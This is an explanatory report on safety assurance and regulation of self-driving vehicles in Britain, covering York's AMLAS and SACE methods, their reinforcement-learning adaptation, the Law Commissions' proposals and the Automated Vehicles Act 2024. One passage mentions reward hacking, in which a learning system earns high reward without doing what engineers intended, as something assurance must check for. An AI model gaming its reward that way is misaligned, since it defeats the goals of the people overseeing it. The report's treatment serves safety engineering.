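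One stage concerns operation outside the planned conditions. For example, a driverless shuttle whose ODD includes only dry weather might encounter rain halfway along its route. The firm must show that the shuttle would recognise the change, that it could hand over control or stop safely, and that the risk would remain acceptable in the meantime.

In SACE, Hawkins and colleagues assume that developers already have an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe", and they exclude groups of vehicles that work together. The argument's main claim is that the system is safe throughout its operational life, but the method covers only work done before deployment, so developers need other methods for the rest. They also need a conventional safety process, which SACE does not prescribe. Its model of such a process draws on aviation practice, so carmakers have to fit it to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 themselves.

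Roger Rivett, a fellow of the AAIP, worked on the early step of finding risks. His 2022 report contains two ontological models, covering the public road system and the vehicle. An ontological model is a structured description of what exists in a domain and how those things are related. According to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Publications*, the models are meant to help identify all the risks of introducing autonomous vehicles. Engineers could use such a model to ask, for instance, how the car might affect each type of road user, but they could still miss some risks.

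### Criticisms, and other kinds of learning

Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) criticised AMLAS in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*. Most of them work at the University of Warwick, and one works at Wayve, a British company that develops self-driving technology. They wrote that AMLAS requires evidence that is complex and expensive to produce. They thought the method concentrated on development and did not fully deal with systems that keep learning on the road. They also criticised its reliance on manual work, with few software tools to manage the evidence or generate the argument.

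Chen and colleagues were proposing their own framework, in which developers fill in spreadsheets that software can turn into argument diagrams. Their complaint about cost still fits the experience with SMIRK, whose safety case required 34 artefacts even though it covered only one pedestrian on an empty road.

Paterson and colleagues have partial replies. Reusing argument patterns can save effort, although they warn that using a pattern where it does not fit is dangerous. The deployment stage includes monitoring on the road, and they plan to extend AMLAS to cover safety throughout a system's life. They accept that larger projects will need practical tools. In September 2026, *Keysight and University of York partner on AI safety validation for SDVs* (Awan, 2026) reported a partnership between York and the test-equipment company Keysight. Their work on AI safety validation may help meet this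 need.

Paterson and colleagues also acknowledge that AMLAS is mainly for supervised learning. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, so there may be no labelled images to check. An action may also look harmless but lead to a crash several steps later. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues adapted the method to such systems and called the result AMLAS-RL. The largest change is in the data stage, where plans for training, internal testing and verification replace the three data sets. Engineers must also check for reward hacking, in which the system earns a high reward without doing what they intended.

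The paper's example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a destination, avoid an obstacle and limit its time in eight unsafe zones. The developers required it to arrive on at least 60% of trips, collide on no more than 10%, and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. In 1,000 internal trials, it arrived on 60.2%, collided on 7.56% and spent an average of 16 steps in the zones. Imrie and colleagues treated these results as meeting the requirements. However, the evidence is weak for the arrival rate, which has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, and for the time limit, because an average of 16 steps is compatible with many trips of more than 20.

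An independent team then ran 500 random trials, with similar results, and 250 trials that started close to the obstacle. The close-start trials exposed a weakness that the random ones had missed. The vehicle reached its destination on only 57.6% of trips and spent an average of 23 steps in unsafe zones, so it failed two of the three requirements. Imrie and colleagues advised going back to the data stage, and the example ends without a vehicle that is ready to deploy. They plan to repeat the work with a physical robot. They also describe another team's 2024 safety case for a reinforcement-learning component on the Quanser QCar, a small research vehicle. That team used only three stages of AMLAS and applied them after the component already existed.

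Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, is further from what AMLAS was designed for. Paterson and colleagues say they are mainly concerned with conventional machine learning rather than generative AI such as large language models. In April 2025, York received £460,000 for SAFER-ADS, a project on how to use frontier AI safely in fully automated driving. The money came from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder, as part of a £59 million programme.

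According to the University of York's *Safe autonomous driving moves a step closer thanks to new ARIA funding* (2025), Burton leads the project. His team planned to use simulated driving to study what happens when safety methods for narrow components, such as object classifiers, have to cover AI with much broader tasks. It also planned to build a safety case compatible with the existing car standards. The team does not appear to have published any results as of early December 2026.

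## 2018 to 2026: McDermid's advice and the route to the Automated Vehicles Act

A safety case only matters if somebody has the authority to accept or reject it. In 2018 British law protected road users mainly through vehicle approval and driver licensing. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act of that year required the transport secretary to list cars that could safely drive themselves, but did not specify how safe they had to be. The Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CCAV), the government unit responsible for self-driving policy, asked the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission to review the law.

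The Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission held three consultations. The first, in November 2018, covered safety assurance and legal liability, and the second, in October 2019, covered passenger services without a driver. The third, *Automated Vehicles* (2020), ran from December 2020 to March 2021 and proposed a complete regulatory system. Across the three, the Commissions received 404 written responses and held more than 350 meetings.

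### What the Law Commissions proposed

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission published their final report in January 2022, and *Automated Vehicles* (2022) is its official summary. The Commissions wanted a clear legal line between self-driving and driver assistance, in which the car steers and brakes while a person watches the road. People are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely requires them to act, and the Commissions thought the law should not blame them for what they miss as a result. A feature would therefore count as self-driving only if it could drive safely and legally with nobody monitoring the road, the vehicle or the way it drove.

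Before a car was launched, regulators would first approve its technology under international or national rules. An authorisation authority would then decide which of the car's features were self-driving. The manufacturer or developer that put the car forward would become its authorised self-driving entity (ASDE). It would have to present a safety case and show that it had the reputation and money to answer for how the car drives.

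If an authorised car ran a red light, the person in the driving seat, whom the Commissions call the user-in-charge, would be immune from prosecution for it. A regulator would raise the matter with the ASDE, mainly to find out what happened and prevent a repeat. If the car had no user-in-charge, a licensed operator would oversee the journey. The regulator would also collect data on cars in use and compare their safety with that of human drivers.

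### What York argued

In June 2019 McDermid welcomed the direction of the review in *Response to: Law Commission announcement about safety assurance scheme*. He wrote that software updates, and eventually cars that learn on the road, would require "dynamic" assurance that keeps up with changes in the car. He wanted extra training for users-in-charge, because the driving test doesn't examine how well someone monitors a machine and takes over in an emergency. He also supported cooperation between industry, regulators and researchers, citing York's work with the British self-driving developer Five AI as an example.

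The Commissions' third consultation covered software updates and a power to make companies inform and train users. But McDermid was commenting on a scheme the Commissions had already outlined, so the overlap does not show that they took these ideas from him.

The AAIP contributed to the first consultation and responded to the third. *Automated Vehicles Consultation Paper 3* (2022), the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's analysis of the responses, records the AAIP's position on two questions about handover. A self-driving car may issue a transition demand, an alert telling the user-in-charge to take over. The Commissions had suggested allowing the user at least ten seconds to do so. At 70 mph a car travels about 313 metres in that time, and the user may have been reading when the alert began.

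The AAIP was one of 28 respondents who raised concerns about how much time people need. The Commissions accepted that there was no clear evidence, but noted that reviews suggested ten seconds may be adequate. They left each ASDE to justify its own figure to the regulator.

The other question was what the car should do if the user doesn't respond. The AAIP and at least 14 other respondents, including Transport for London (TfL) and several insurers and law firms, thought a car should count as self-driving only if it could then stop outside a live lane of traffic. The Commissions disagreed. They had found no consensus on what counted as a safe stop on a motorway, and preferred to weigh how often the car issued demands, how often users ignored them and what happened next. As a minimum, they expected a controlled stop in lane.

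A car stopped in the middle lane of a motorway endangers everyone behind it, so the disagreement was substantial. The regulator could still decide that stopping in lane was not enough for a particular car.

### The 2022 data-ethics report

McDermid contributed more directly to the UK government's *Responsible Innovation in Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022). CCAV commissioned it from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government advisory body, to inform the new safety rules. McDermid and Jack Stilgoe, a professor at University College London who studies how governments handle new technologies, were its expert contributors. The CDEI also interviewed 32 specialists and consulted the Law Commissions and regulators, so it is hard to attribute any one recommendation to McDermid.

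The CDEI added detail to much of the procedure the Commissions had outlined. A company would first test its car with a safety driver. It would then submit a safety case report for an agreed ODD and a description of how it manages safety. If the authority approved the car, the company would publish a summary of the safety case. An operator running cars with no user-in-charge would write a further safety case for its own service.

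If the company later retrained its pedestrian detector, the car on the road would no longer be exactly the car the authority had examined. The CDEI wanted the authority to define which changes were big enough to require a new authorisation. This is close to the dynamic assurance McDermid had called for in 2019.

Two other recommendations resemble York's methods. One is that companies write a "Safe and Ethical Operational Concept", a set of high-level principles for how the car should behave. SACE, which York had published a month earlier, requires a safe operating concept. The other is that companies report how well their training data fit the ODD. AMLAS likewise requires relevant data, although the CDEI's main concern was bias against some groups of people. Given these similarities and McDermid's role, York probably influenced both recommendations.

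The CDEI also wanted companies to design cars so that investigators could reconstruct the key decisions before a collision or near miss. It proposed a joint committee on ethics and safety, with both experts and lay members, to advise the regulators.

McDermid was also a non-executive director of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, from 2019 to 2024. By May 2026 he and Stilgoe were among the ten members of the Expert Advisory Panel of the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles. The panel aims to meet every quarter and advises on putting the 2024 Act into practice, but has no power to make decisions.

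### What reached the Act

The Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024. According to the Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*, the Act adopts many of the Law Commissions' recommendations. Section 1 sets out the legal test for self-driving. Section 2 requires a statement of safety principles, to which the transport secretary must have particular regard when applying the test. Section 38 requires the transport secretary to monitor how authorised cars perform and report every year. The Act also provides for sanctions against companies and independent investigation of incidents.

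The government published draft principles in June 2026 in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). The table compares earlier proposals with the Act and this draft.

| Proposal | Who made it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A self-driving car must drive safely and legally without monitoring | Law Commissions | In section 1 of the Act |
| The transport secretary publishes a safety standard | Law Commissions | In section 2, which also sets minimum aims for it |
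| Compare automated cars with British drivers | Law Commissions | In draft principle 10 |
| Do not shift risk onto particular groups, such as cyclists | Law Commissions and CDEI | In draft principle 6 |
| The company presents a safety case | Law Commissions and CDEI | In a draft United Nations regulation; details of British authorisation still to come |
| Cars whose key decisions investigators can reconstruct | CDEI | Not in the draft principles; the department prefers to deal with explainability elsewhere |
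| An ethics and safety committee with lay members | CDEI | Not in the Act; CCAV has a panel of specialists |
| Stop outside a live lane if the user ignores a transition demand | AAIP and others | Rejected by the Law Commissions as a general condition; the draft principles leave handover to other rules |

The Act has the same structure and much of the same vocabulary as the Law Commissions' report, so the Commissions' influence is easy to trace. McDermid's is much harder to trace. Safety cases, for example, were common in other high-risk industries long before the review, and the Commissions discussed them in their third consultation. Many respondents also asked for continued monitoring after launch.

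If countries adopt the draft United Nations regulation, it should come into force in early 2027. A company could use AMLAS and SACE to prepare parts of the safety case the regulation requires, but the draft principles don't call for any particular method.

### How to measure a careful and competent driver

In their third consultation, the Law Commissions asked how safe an automated car should be. Of the 89 people and organisations that responded, 22 chose "as safe as a competent and careful human driver" and 24 chose "safer than the average human driver". Another five preferred a standard based on accidents for which a human driver would be at fault, and 38 wanted none of the three. The Commissions concluded that this was a political question for ministers.

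Ministers then proposed the competent and careful driver as the standard, which 56% of respondents to a government consultation supported and 39% opposed. Under the Act, the principles must aim for automated cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for roads to be safer than they would be without these cars. The 2026 draft sets the standard at "equivalent" to such drivers. This is a higher standard than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone.

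The usual objection is that nobody has defined this driver precisely enough to test a car against. The International Underwriting Association, which represents insurers, had asked the Commissions for a measurable definition, perhaps based on the frequency and severity of incidents. The department's call for evidence in 2025 produced no clear definition either. Members of the public in government workshops found the phrase somewhat ambiguous.

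The department's answer is to test how the vehicle behaves. Most of the ten draft principles describe things an examiner could look for, such as anticipating hazards, keeping control, behaving predictably and adapting to the weather. Two British agencies have already adapted the framework that driving examiners use, initially to assess cars for pilot schemes. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach, in which the benchmark is a driver good enough to begin training as an examiner.

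This makes the standard easier to apply, but it rests on the assumption that a car that behaves well in an assessment will also be safe over millions of miles. An examiner can make that assumption about a human learner, who shares the examiner's understanding of roads and people. Several respondents to the Law Commissions warned that automated cars make different mistakes from humans. A car could complete a faultless test drive and still have a detector that fails in conditions the drive did not include. Evidence about the detector itself is therefore also needed, and the department plans to use simulation and track tests alongside driving on real roads.

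Some respondents wanted a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The department replied that British pilots would be too small to show whether a car had met it. The best evidence the department cites is from Waymo, an American robotaxi company, whose researchers found that its cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. A British pilot with 100 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would need more than 11 years to cover that distance. Deaths are rarer than serious injuries, so comparing deaths would take longer.

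The department also said that collision rates vary between types of road, that some police forces have had problems recording collisions, and that crash figures arrive too late to inform the decision to authorise a car. These are good reasons not to make authorisation depend on a number. Measurement is still needed, because the transport secretary must report each year on whether the Act's two aims are being met. The Law Commissions had said that any standard needed to be measurable and that this would not be easy.

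Others thought the standard too low for machines that never get tired. The department replied that nobody had defined a higher one, and that asking for more than the draft United Nations regulation would delay cars that could save lives. HORIBA MIRA, a vehicle-engineering company that worked with York on a safety framework for low-speed vehicles, had suggested a compromise to the Law Commissions, in which countries would agree on the tests and each would decide which results its population could accept.

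### The position in late 2026

Most of the Act is not yet in force. Wright, Argo and Machin (2026) explain in *UK Government’s call for evidence on automated vehicle regulation* that almost all its provisions depend on secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under an Act. The government asked for evidence on these rules between December 2025 and March 2026. GreenFleet's *Call for evidence to shape self-driving vehicle framework* reported that a further consultation would follow in the second half of 2026, but it does not appear to have opened by early December.

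The consultation on the safety principles closed on 9 September. In *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, the roads minister, Lightwood (2026), said that the final version would go to Parliament for approval in 2027. The full system is expected in late 2027, according to *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026), Beyond the Vote's summary of his letter to a parliamentary committee.

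Companies can already apply to run pilots without a safety driver. Jones Day's *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads* (2026) sets out the approvals they need under guidance from March 2026:

- approval and registration of the vehicle
- a vehicle special order, which exempts it from certain regulations
- a place on the transport secretary's list under the 2018 Act
- a permit under Part 5 of the 2024 Act, if it will carry passengers

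The pilots rely on the older list because the new authorisation process does not exist yet and no company can become an ASDE. Part 5 came into force on 15 May 2026 with a few exceptions. One exception, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*, is the section on civil sanctions for breaking the permit rules.

On 3 September, Uber and the British developer Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London in self-driving cars with a licensed driver at the wheel. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that TfL had licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles, so the driver must be ready to intervene and remains legally responsible. By then, no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the new permit process.

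A driverless service in London also needs TfL's consent. When the London Assembly Transport Committee published *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* in October 2026, TfL had promised guidance on how it would decide but had given no date for it. The committee was not convinced that safety results from American cities would apply to London's complex streets. Under draft principle 10, which addresses the same problem, any comparison with human drivers should use data from similar places and circumstances.
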